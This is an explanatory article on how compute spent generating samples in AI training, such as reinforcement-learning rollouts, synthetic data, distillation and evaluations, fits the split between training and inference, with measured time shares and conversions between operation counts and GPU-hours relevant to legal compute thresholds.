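# How to count the compute that AI training spends on generating samples

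## What do "training" and "inference" mean, and which workloads fall between them?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text. Training is the use of computation to find good values for the parameters. Inference is running a model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question, without changing its parameters. Each answer takes a little more computation. Denain and Wu (2026) observe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that, in the popular picture, AI companies use their chips only for training and inference. Several laws also depend on this distinction, because they place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

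The distinction between training and inference has become harder to apply because developers now run models heavily while making them. A model learns to reason by attempting problems and being scored, and each attempt is inference inside a training run. Developers also use existing models to write training text and teach smaller models, and they test new versions at length. There is no agreed rule for whether to count this computation as training or inference.

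### The operations, followed through one sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees." might be six tokens, counting the full stop. In a forward pass, the computer runs the tokens through all the model's layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Water boils at 100", the model might give "degrees" a probability of 0.30. Inference requires only forward passes. To write text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs another forward pass, repeating this for each new token.

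Training adds two steps. The backward pass starts from the error (the right token got a probability of 0.30, and the ideal is 1) and works back through the layers, computing which small change to each parameter would shrink the error. The parameter update then moves each parameter slightly in that direction, so "degrees" might get 0.31 next time. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a token takes roughly three times as many operations in training as in inference, according to the derivation in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Existing text already contains every next token, so in training a single forward pass can cover all positions in a sentence at once, which isn't possible when writing new text.

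Pre-training is the first large run, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. The example sentence appears on a web page in that corpus and goes through a forward pass, backward pass and update along with many others. Post-training is all later training of the same model. One form, supervised fine-tuning, trains on prepared demonstrations, such as the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" paired with the example sentence. It uses the same three operations on much less text.

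Reinforcement learning, another form of post-training, supplies only the question and a way of checking answers. The model writes, say, eight complete answers, called rollouts. A checker compares them with the stored value of 100, and the training software makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If one is "Water boils at 100 degrees", that sentence passes through the model twice, first when the model generates it token by token, and then as a training example with a backward pass. When a user asks the same question after release, the model writes the same sentence but no update follows. This inference, done to answer users and customers, is called serving.

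### What people count, and why

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and is the unit used in compute thresholds. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, whatever work it does. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's theoretical peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak it actually achieves. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's database of models, gives a utilisation of around 30–50% for large distributed training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, would execute 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its peak. At typical utilisation, it would execute between a third and a half of that.

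A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets one at 10²⁵. The main argument for such thresholds, given by Heim and Koessler, is that more training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, and they estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in chip rental, which keeps most small developers out of scope.

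All of this assumes that two people counting the same run would get about the same number. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard measurement method existed, though they did not think the details mattered much while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10% error equals less than a month of growth.

### Why two categories used to be enough

Heim and Koessler had good reason to recommend counting only pre-training compute. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, according to a joint 2025 post by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler's own figures were similar. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14%, which would still leave pre-training with 88% of the total. Swift, a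 small robotics model, was an exception at about 200%. Heim and Koessler also argued that the known scaling laws, which are measured relations between compute and model performance, describe only pre-training, and that outside developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so every variant would need a new measurement.

The older convention for measuring compute also made it safe to use "inference" to mean serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, people commonly counted the FLOP required to train the final version of a system. Anything a developer generated with models along the way either fell outside that definition or was part of post-training, which used too little compute to matter.

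The 2025 post presented the 90–99% figure as a description of the past. It argued that developers had come to rely on methods that use a lot of compute and fit poorly into the old sum.

### Four workloads that break the split

Rollouts in reinforcement learning are the largest change in how training works. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop in which the current model generates attempts (the rollouts), something scores them, and an update changes the model. Each round needs fresh attempts because the model has changed, whereas pre-training works through a fixed body of text. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes. So does scoring it with a reward model, a separate model whose parameters stay frozen during this stage, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance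 Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. Only the update needs backward passes. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes an unusually heavy design in which a small model learns to suggest useful concepts for solving a problem. The design scores each suggestion by having a second, frozen model attempt the problem many times with it. In a representative training step of about 413 seconds, the frozen model's attempts took about 300 seconds, judging them took about 85, and the parameter update took about 10.

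Synthetic-data generation means running a model to write training data. The generating model performs forward passes, and its parameters don't change. The backward passes come later, when a developer trains on the text, possibly on other machines and for a different model. Developers can use a synthetic corpus in several training runs, whereas rollouts lose most of their value once the model has changed. The category's boundaries are unclear. The joint post from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers mentions models that rate and filter existing data, or expand a mathematics problem into worked steps. It also cites Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers used models to generate practice environments for post-training, including tool specifications, tasks and grading rubrics.

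Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or output probabilities of a teacher model, usually to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run and keeps much of the teacher's ability. Meta made its smaller Llama 4 models this way from a larger one, Behemoth. The teacher runs only forward passes, as in inference, while the student goes through forward passes, backward passes and updates, as in training. If the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, the teacher also has to process the training text. If it learns from text that the teacher wrote, distillation is the same as training on synthetic data.

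An evaluation run measures a model by testing it. The model answers, and software or another model marks the answers, again using only forward passes. The output does not become training data. Developers run tests to see which ideas work before they commit to a large training run, and they test finished models for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to identify models that deserve scrutiny, then using evaluations to help decide which safeguards those models need.

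### What the chips do and what the work is for

Two tests could classify all this work as training or inference. Under an operations test, computation is training if it belongs to a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, and inference if it consists only of forward passes. Under a purpose test, it is training if developers run it to produce or change a model, and inference if they run it to answer users.

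| Work | What the chips do | What it is for | Operations test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Forward, backward, update | Making a model | Training | Training |
| Serving | Forward | Answering users | Inference | Inference |
| Rollouts | Forward | Attempts the model learns from | Inference | Training |
| Synthetic-data generation | Forward | Text for later training | Inference | Training |
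| Distillation, teacher's part | Forward | Targets for the student | Inference | Training |
| Distillation, student's part | Forward, backward, update | Making the student | Training | Training |
| Evaluation runs | Forward | Measuring a model | Inference | Training, if measuring is part of making |

Engineers mostly use "training" and "inference" in the sense of the operations test. In current systems, an inference engine generates the rollouts and a separate training engine computes the gradients (the output of the backward pass). *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the small numerical differences that arise between the two engines even though both load the same parameters. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 8 nodes "for training" and 20 "for inference" in one reinforcement-learning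 run, although people outside the field would call the whole run training. Usage also varies within the field. Besta and colleagues point out that many papers reserve "inference" for the scoring stage, although generating the attempts is inference too.

Gholipour and colleagues come closer to the purpose test. They accept that rollouts and serving often run on the same software, but argue that they are different workloads. The trainer has the whole batch of tasks in advance, while a server waits for users to send requests. Rollout generation is judged by how soon enough attempts are ready for the next update, so one very long attempt can hold up the rest. The probabilities recorded during generation also feed into the update. These differences are in scheduling and in how the output is used. A single forward pass involves the same arithmetic either way, so counting operations can't distinguish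 rollouts from serving. The hardware doesn't always distinguish them either, since one system in the survey, ROSE, uses idle serving GPUs for reinforcement learning.

Both tests give awkward results in some cases. The operations test would class almost all of the 413-second step above as inference, though the update could not happen without that work. The purpose test requires knowing what someone intended, and intentions can change after the computation, as when a company serves a customer and later trains on the conversation. The purpose test must also cover work that doesn't achieve its purpose. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, scores each attempt against the others in its group. Gholipour and colleagues note that a group whose attempts all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update, yet those attempts still take compute to generate.

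Evaluation runs are the hardest to classify. A safety test is not serving, but if it leaves the parameters unchanged and yields no training data, it is training only in a loose sense. Some evaluations also include backward passes. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model before testing it, to bring out its full capabilities. The operations test classes that fine-tuning as training, although its purpose is measurement.

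## How much of reinforcement learning is sample generation, and how large have these runs become?

The operations test and the purpose test classify rollouts differently, so the gap between the two counts depends on how much of a reinforcement-learning run goes into generating them. In most published measurements, generation takes between half and four-fifths of the running time. This share varies with answer length, task and software. Some newer systems generate samples and update the model at the same time, so for them the share of running time is no longer a useful measure.

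### One training step in order

A step begins with a batch of prompts, which are questions or tasks for the model. The training software sends them to the machines that generate text, and the model answers each prompt several times. Each answer is called a rollout. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for speeding up this loop, used 128 prompts with eight answers each, or 1,024 rollouts per step. Larger runs use more, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives about 8,000 per step as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters.

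Scoring comes next. A program checks mathematics answers and runs code against tests, and a reward model or another language model scores answers that no program can check.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then turns the scores into a learning signal by comparing each answer with the others for the same prompt. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) For each answer it computes an advantage:

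advantage = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

In this formula, r is the answer's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model answers the boiling-point question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

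The training engine runs a forward and a backward pass over all eight answers. For each token, it divides the token's probability under the current parameters by the probability recorded when the model wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Increasing the total makes tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. Most implementations limit the ratio so that one batch can't change the model too much. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives no extra credit once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.28. The paper also shows that the signal is strongest when half the answers in a group are right, because the scores vary most then.

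The step ends when the new parameters reach the generating machines, since the next batch of answers should come from the updated model. When the same GPUs both train and generate, the changeover is quick. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it took between 0.2% and 3.6% of GPU time in their tests. Copying the parameters to another cluster takes longer. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured transfers of up to 145 seconds, even over a fast link. More than 95% of the values did not change between successive versions of the model, so they shortened the transfer by sending only the values that did.

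### Measured shares of the time

In a synchronous system, the update starts only after every rollout in the batch has finished, so the stages run in sequence and their times add up to the step time. Nearly all published figures for generation's share come from synchronous systems.

The lowest figures are in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 16 Huawei Ascend processors. Over the first 60 steps, rollouts took 49% of the average step's time. That figure is probably low for a run meant to teach reasoning, because the prompt and answer lengths came from a week of customer requests to a Microsoft Azure service, and those answers are shorter than the ones models write in reasoning training. When the researchers lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning, the share rose to 58%.

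*RollPacker* (Gao and colleagues) reports timings for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Generating the answers took 72% of the time on mathematics, 66% on code and 71% on tasks where a second language model judged the answers. Scoring took 5%, 13% and 7%, and updating the model took 21–23% in all three. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to 70% for answers of 16,000 tokens, although its chart comes from a smaller model with a 4,000-token limit. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms, all on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

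| Source | Model and task | Share of time on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32B model, answer lengths from customer traffic | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same, with longer answers | 58% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1.5B model, average of four algorithms | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues, *RollPacker* | 14B model, up to 16,000 tokens | 66–72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
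| Gao and colleagues, *ROSE* | 8B and 32B models acting in simulated environments | Over 70% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | "Typical training tasks" | 70–80% |

These figures are approximate. Cheng and colleagues give 70–80% in their analysis but 75–80% in their introduction, and Chang and colleagues write of "over 70%" before reporting 65%. Most of these groups were building systems to make rollouts faster, which gives them a reason to measure workloads where rollouts are slow. Gholipour and colleagues had less of a stake in the result, and they cite earlier measurements of 85%, and of over 90% for very long outputs.

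An average share can hide large differences between runs. In the step times that Chang and colleagues report, rollouts took 74% of the step with GRPO but 54% with DAPO, a variant that generates extra rollouts and discards groups whose answers all score alike. The two runs used different sets of mathematics problems, so the algorithm may not be the cause. Chang and colleagues then added their own speed-up, which reuses text from earlier answers to the same prompt as guesses for the model to check. With the same model, problems and algorithms, the average share fell from 65% to about half. A change of software can therefore affect the share as much as a change of task.

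### What raises or lowers the share

Longer answers raise the share of a run spent generating samples, because the model writes token by token but trains on a whole answer at once. Zhang and colleagues report that a single rollout stage for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model takes 15 to 20 minutes. Cheng and colleagues observe that a model writes more tokens for some tasks as it improves, so a share measured in the first steps may be too low for the whole run.

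A few very long answers can take up much of the rollout time. In the *RollPacker* measurements, three-quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to the limit of 16,000. In the *BatchGen* (2026) traces, the final eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30–80% of the rollout time and left most GPUs idle. Cheng and colleagues found that waiting for the slowest machine wasted half of all GPU time in one run of a 32-billion-parameter model.

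A large rollout share therefore partly reflects idle hardware. Jacob and colleagues measured this in four combinations of task and hardware, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Between 13% and 30% of GPU-hours were spent waiting, and another 3–10% were lost to inefficient generation, because a GPU produces far fewer tokens per second when it has only a few answers left to work on. Overall, the systems reached 57–83% of the throughput the same hardware could have delivered. If rollouts take 70% of the training time, the chips may be generating text for well under 70% of it.

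In agent tasks, the model works over several turns with tools or a simulated environment, and after each turn it has to read the environment's reply before it writes again. In the *ROSE* measurements, 77% of the tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model's rollouts, and 86% in the 32-billion model's, were tokens the model read. A model can read many tokens in one forward pass, which makes better use of the chips, so extra GPUs shorten these rollouts more than ordinary ones. They cut the smaller model's average rollout time from 607 to 435 seconds. Agents also spend time waiting for tools, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which the GPUs compute training updates while tool calls continue.

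The number of rollouts per prompt has a less direct effect. Each extra answer adds work to both generation and the update, so generation's share of the compute need not change much. The share rises when developers generate answers that never reach the update, as they do with DAPO. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, each update used 128 prompts with up to 128 answers each, or 16,384 rollouts. Plain GRPO generated exactly that many, while DAPO generated 49,152 because it sampled three times as many prompts to get enough useful ones.

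Their own method first tries 32 answers per prompt and drops prompts that turn out too easy or too hard, which brings the total to 24,576. With this method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 10.6 million rollouts to reach 44% average accuracy on mathematics tests, compared with 16.0 million with GRPO and 42.0 million with DAPO. The same improvement can therefore take very different amounts of sampling, and a count of training compute that includes rollouts would also include the wasted samples.

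### What overlapping the stages changes

Some systems reduce the waiting without changing what the model learns from. Jacob and colleagues observe that the parameters must stay fixed until the last answer arrives, but the backward passes for finished answers can begin earlier. Their system moves unfinished answers onto fewer GPUs and uses the rest for training, and it ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the ordinary synchronous design. *RollPacker* postpones prompts that produce long answers and processes them together in occasional long rounds. Zhang and colleagues sort answers by length and train on the short ones first, which cut their measure of idle time from 74% to under 6%.

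Asynchronous systems let the model learn from answers that a slightly older version of it wrote. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used one group of GPUs to generate rollouts continuously and another to train. The generators received each new version of the parameters as soon as it was ready, even in the middle of an answer, and the trainers paused if they got eight versions ahead. This design reached about the same final accuracy as a more conventional one, which generated a whole batch before training on it, but it used less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle.

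*RollPacker* is more cautious about learning from old answers, arguing that it often reduces accuracy and that many practitioners therefore avoid it. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues are some evidence against this loss of accuracy, at least for mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Asynchrony also makes the rollout share harder to state. When some machines generate samples while others train, the two activities overlap, and the closest substitute for a share of step time is the share of hardware assigned to each. By that measure, the Olmo 3 reinforcement-learning run that used 20 nodes for inference and 8 for training was 71% rollouts, close to most of the figures in the table. The division is less clear in the *Avalon-M1* system, where the same GPUs alternate between generating and training. Answers that are unfinished when an update begins continue afterwards under the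 new parameters, so two versions of the model can write parts of the same answer.

### Where the rollouts run

Developers generate rollouts with the inference engines that also serve customers, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. To write one token, a chip must read all of the model's parameters from memory. An inference engine works on many answers at once so that they share each read, and it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every token. Training needs more memory per copy of the model and arranges the GPUs differently. In one setup that Jacob and colleagues tested, eight GPUs held eight copies of the model for generation but four copies, on two GPUs each, for training.

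Engines also offer speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. With it, Cheng and colleagues generated rollouts 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast on average and shortened whole training runs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3. It also makes operations harder to count, because the main model rejects some of the drafted tokens, which take computation but appear in no answer.

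The shared software also lets developers run rollouts on serving GPUs. Gao and colleagues write in *ROSE* that many companies keep separate clusters for rollouts and serving, and that the serving clusters have to be large enough for sudden peaks in demand. When they replayed a day of real customer requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the GPUs used 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. This is weak evidence about a large provider's whole fleet, but it shows why developers might want to use the spare capacity.

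The system keeps the customers' model and the model in training loaded on the same GPUs. Customers' requests take priority, and rollouts move elsewhere when traffic rises. With 16–48 training GPUs and 16–64 serving GPUs, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on fixed sets of GPUs, and responses to customers stayed within their time limits.

*ModelLess* (2026) instead lends whole groups of GPUs, with one model loaded at a time. This leaves more memory for customers' long conversations than keeping two large models loaded, but handing over the GPUs takes some seconds. The borrowed GPUs run work such as rollouts and batch inference, meaning customers' jobs that can wait. The paper also describes RLBoost, an earlier system that runs rollouts on spare production GPUs and on cheap cloud capacity that the provider may withdraw at any time.

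A developer would have to log each job separately to tell serving from training on shared hardware. Even that would not fully solve the problem in the *ROSE* system, where one GPU can do both in the same second.

Developers could also generate samples on chips designed for inference. Jacob and colleagues point out that separate pools for generation and training would let a developer use specialised hardware for each, though they ran both stages on the same general-purpose GPUs in their own tests.

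### The size of these runs beside pre-training

The largest run that Khatri and colleagues report trained a model with 8 billion parameters and took 100,000 GPU-hours. Their whole study took more than 400,000. They say that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model released the same year as their study, also used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, on older chips, and that this was 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

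Commercial runs may be far larger. Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that post-training can last for days on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. One day on 100,000 GPUs would be 2.4 million GPU-hours, 24 times the R1-Zero figure. They don't name a run of that size, so their statement describes what they think is possible and isn't a measurement.

Evidence about growth comes mainly from the companies themselves. Citing OpenAI and xAI, Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Neither figure includes the amount of compute the earlier model used for reinforcement learning, so even after a tenfold rise, reinforcement learning could use a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training or much more than pre-training.

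Epoch AI's 2025 forecast started from the same step between o1 and o3. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest training runs by about 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training budgets, roughly fourfold a year. If it started at roughly R1-Zero's share, 4% of pre-training compute, it would need a 25-fold increase to match pre-training, which is less than two tenfold steps.

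The 2026 measurements above don't test the forecast. They come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and include no totals for the commercial models that Epoch AI had in mind. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether reinforcement learning now uses as much compute as pre-training in the leading models.

### How much more compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this kind of growth brings smaller gains than it seems to. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both showed accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute the finished model used to think about each question. Accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in either kind of compute, but the gain was about half as large for reinforcement learning.

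If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings half the gain of a tenfold increase in thinking, matching a hundredfold increase in thinking takes four tenfold steps instead of two, or a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The argument gets stronger as runs grow, because each tenfold step then multiplies total training compute by a larger factor. When reinforcement learning takes 4% as much compute as pre-training, raising it tenfold adds about a third to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

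The obvious weakness is that the ratio of slopes comes from charts by one company for one kind of test. Khatri and colleagues offer a way to check whether a constant ratio is plausible, because they ran reinforcement learning at many sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises. In the paper's best recipe, called ScaleRL, B is about 2, so the model has made a tenth of the possible gain at a third of M and nine-tenths at three times M. That ninefold increase in compute produces most of the possible gain, and any further compute adds less than a tenth.

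Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. If the curve also holds for larger models, there is no fixed ratio between the amounts of reinforcement learning compute and thinking time that produce the same improvement. Extra training compute improves results far more than Ord's ratio implies in the steep middle part of a run, and hardly at all near the ceiling. A straight line on OpenAI's chart could be the middle of such a curve.

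The ceiling can rise without extra training compute. It went from 52% to 61% of problems when Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Ord's ratio compares two ways of using compute on a given model, but developers change both the model and the recipe between generations.

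Other results suggest that extra compute stops helping when nothing else changes. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how best to divide a sampling budget, on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They define the budget as the number of problems per batch, times the rollouts per problem, times the number of updates. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments it stayed at 512, though they tried up to 2,048. They attribute this to a limit on how much a fixed model can learn from a fixed set of problems, much as making a model larger eventually stops helping if the training text stays the same.

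Ord's comparison is also between a cost that a developer pays once and one that recurs. A hundredfold increase in thinking applies to every question a user asks, while the cost of training is spread over all of them. For a model with enough users, the 10,000-fold increase in training could still be cheaper, if a developer can afford it at all. The two options also overlap, because Ord attributes most of the gains from reinforcement learning to its teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. The ScaleRL experiments fit that view. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher ceiling.

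## Why do operation counts and GPU-hours disagree about the same run?

Most measurements so far are shares of time, but laws set their thresholds in operations. A chip does far less arithmetic per hour when it generates text than when it trains a model, so generating samples may take three-quarters of a run's GPU-hours but only a quarter of its operations.

### Operations per token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices of parameters by the numbers that represent the text. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations to generate a token if the inference engine stores its results for earlier tokens.

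Training on a token starts with the same forward pass, which takes 2P operations. For each matrix, the backward pass then does two more multiplications of the same size. One computes how the error depends on the matrix's input, a result the layer below needs, and the other computes how the error depends on the parameters. Across all matrices, each takes about 2P operations, so a trained token takes about 6P in total. The parameter update happens once per batch, so it adds almost nothing per token.

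Both formulas assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, P is the number of parameters active for a given token.

Published counts come close to these formulas for short texts. *Trust the Critic More* (2026), which trains a model of about 4 billion parameters to write proofs, gives 8.04 billion operations per generated token, almost exactly 2P. It adds 589,824 operations for every token already in the context, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. At about 13,600 tokens of context, these extra operations equal 2P. An answer of 16,000 tokens therefore takes about 59% more operations than 2P per token, and one of 50,000 tokens, the limit in that run, takes about 2.8 times as many.

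Long answers therefore take a disproportionate amount of compute, so a count based on average length is too low. *Trust the Critic More* compares this estimate with an exact count for two runs, and the errors were 4.0% and 5.5%.

The 6P formula can be checked against figures in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026). The model has about 3.31 billion active parameters per token, so 6P is 19.9 billion operations. The paper reports 22.8 billion per trained token for texts of about 8,000 tokens, which is 15% more than the formula gives, and 40.9 billion for texts of about 131,000 tokens, which is roughly double.

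### Generation's share of the operations

If the model trains on every generated token once, each token takes 2P operations to write and 6P to learn from. Generation is then 2 out of 8, or 25%, of the total. More generally, if the model trains on each generated token n times on average, generation's share is

share = 2P / (2P + 6P × n) = 1 / (1 + 3n)

| Use of the generated tokens | Operations to generate, per token | Operations to train, per generated token | Generation's share |
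|---|---|---|---|
| Four training passes over each token | 2P | 24P | 8% |
| One pass over each token | 2P | 6P | 25% |
| One pass, a third of the tokens kept | 2P | 2P | 50% |
| One pass, a quarter of the tokens kept | 2P | 1.5P | 57% |

Real runs fall in different rows. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on each answer once. The DAPO runs, which generated 49,152 rollouts for every 16,384 they trained on, belong in the third row if the discarded answers were as long as the others. Raj and colleagues also discard groups of answers that all earn the same reward. At the last step of their released run, they kept 2,048 answers and discarded 238, which puts generation's share at about 27%. In an unreleased version, they kept 2,040 and discarded 610, which puts it at about 30%.

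The formula leaves out scoring. A reward model adds a forward pass over each answer, and some algorithms add another by a frozen older copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far. One such pass raises the total per token to 10P and lowers generation's share to 20%.

### The ninefold gap

Suppose generation takes 75% of a run's GPU time, a typical share in the published measurements, and the model trains on every token once. Generation then does 25% of the run's operations, and the updates do the other 75%. If the run takes 100 GPU-hours, generation does a third of a percent of the operations per GPU-hour and the updates do 3%, so the updates do nine times as many operations per GPU-hour.

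Raj and colleagues measured utilisation of 25–27% while continuing their model's pre-training. If the updates in the example ran at 27% utilisation, generation would run at 3%, and the whole run would average 9%.

Changing the number of training passes would also change the time shares. At the same speeds, four passes over each token would lengthen the updates from 25 hours to 100. Generation would then account for 43% of the time and 8% of the operations, so the ratio between the two shares would be even larger than before.

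### Why generation does so little arithmetic

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses the roofline model, a standard model of hardware, to describe the time needed to write tokens. The roofline model assumes the chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so it takes the longer of the two times. The data include the language model's parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens.

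Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, and a model has 32 billion parameters stored in two bytes each. The chip must read all the parameters to generate a token, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so a chip writing a single answer uses 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. If it writes 128 answers together, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, and utilisation can rise to at most 38%. The chip must also read each answer's own stored results, which grow as the answer gets longer and keep utilisation below that limit.

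The update doesn't face this limit to the same degree, since each reading of the parameters serves thousands of tokens at once.

Utilisation falls further as shorter answers finish, because fewer remain to share each read of the model's weights from memory. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on a Cantonese model in two sizes, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the elapsed time.

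When Cheng and colleagues doubled the GPUs available for rollouts, training ran only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If a developer kept the extra GPUs for the whole run, GPU-hours would rise by more than half while the operation count stayed the same. GPUs that sit idle waiting for the slowest answer also add GPU-hours without adding operations.

Some GPU-hours involve almost no model arithmetic. In the short first stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2*, restarting the inference engine and sending it the new parameters took 15% of the time for the smaller model and 5% for the larger. DeepSeek's software also spent time moving models out of GPU memory after most stages of a step to make room for the next.

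### Converting one measure into the other

A developer can count a run's operations from its tokens, or estimate them from its GPU-hours. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give a formula for each. Outside analysts often have to go in the other direction. Denain and Wu estimated what companies spent on their final training runs with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

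Dividing the operation count by the GPU's peak speed, its utilisation and 3,600 seconds per hour gives the GPU-hours. For most models, the calculation uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that of an Nvidia H800 working with 16-bit numbers. It assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because it consists largely of inference, where utilisation is lower. The main text of their post gives a range of 5–20%, but the appendix gives 1–10%, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution used in their simulation. The post does not explain the difference.

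The choice of range matters a great deal for a run that consists mostly of reinforcement learning. A run of 10²³ operations would take between 140,000 and 560,000 GPU-hours under the range in the main text, and between 280,000 and 2.8 million under the one in the appendix. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run could cost anywhere from about $280,000 to about $5.6 million. The choice has less effect on the totals that Denain and Wu published if most of the operations were pre-training, as in the older models.

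The peak speed also varies. Denain and Wu used 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for one model in their sample that was trained with 8-bit numbers. With this higher peak, the same operations in the same number of hours count as lower utilisation.

Measurements that connect the two counts within a single reinforcement-learning run are rare. *Trust the Critic More* includes one for a run on 32 GPUs, with a straight line fitted to 196 training steps:

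GPU-hours per step = 6.11 + 27.41 × (generation operations / 10¹⁸)

Within that run, operation counts are a fair guide to GPU-hours. Across steps, the two had a correlation of 0.87, so differences in generation explain about three-quarters of the variation in GPU-hours. The slope corresponds to about 10¹³ operations per second per GPU, which would be 1% of an H800's peak.

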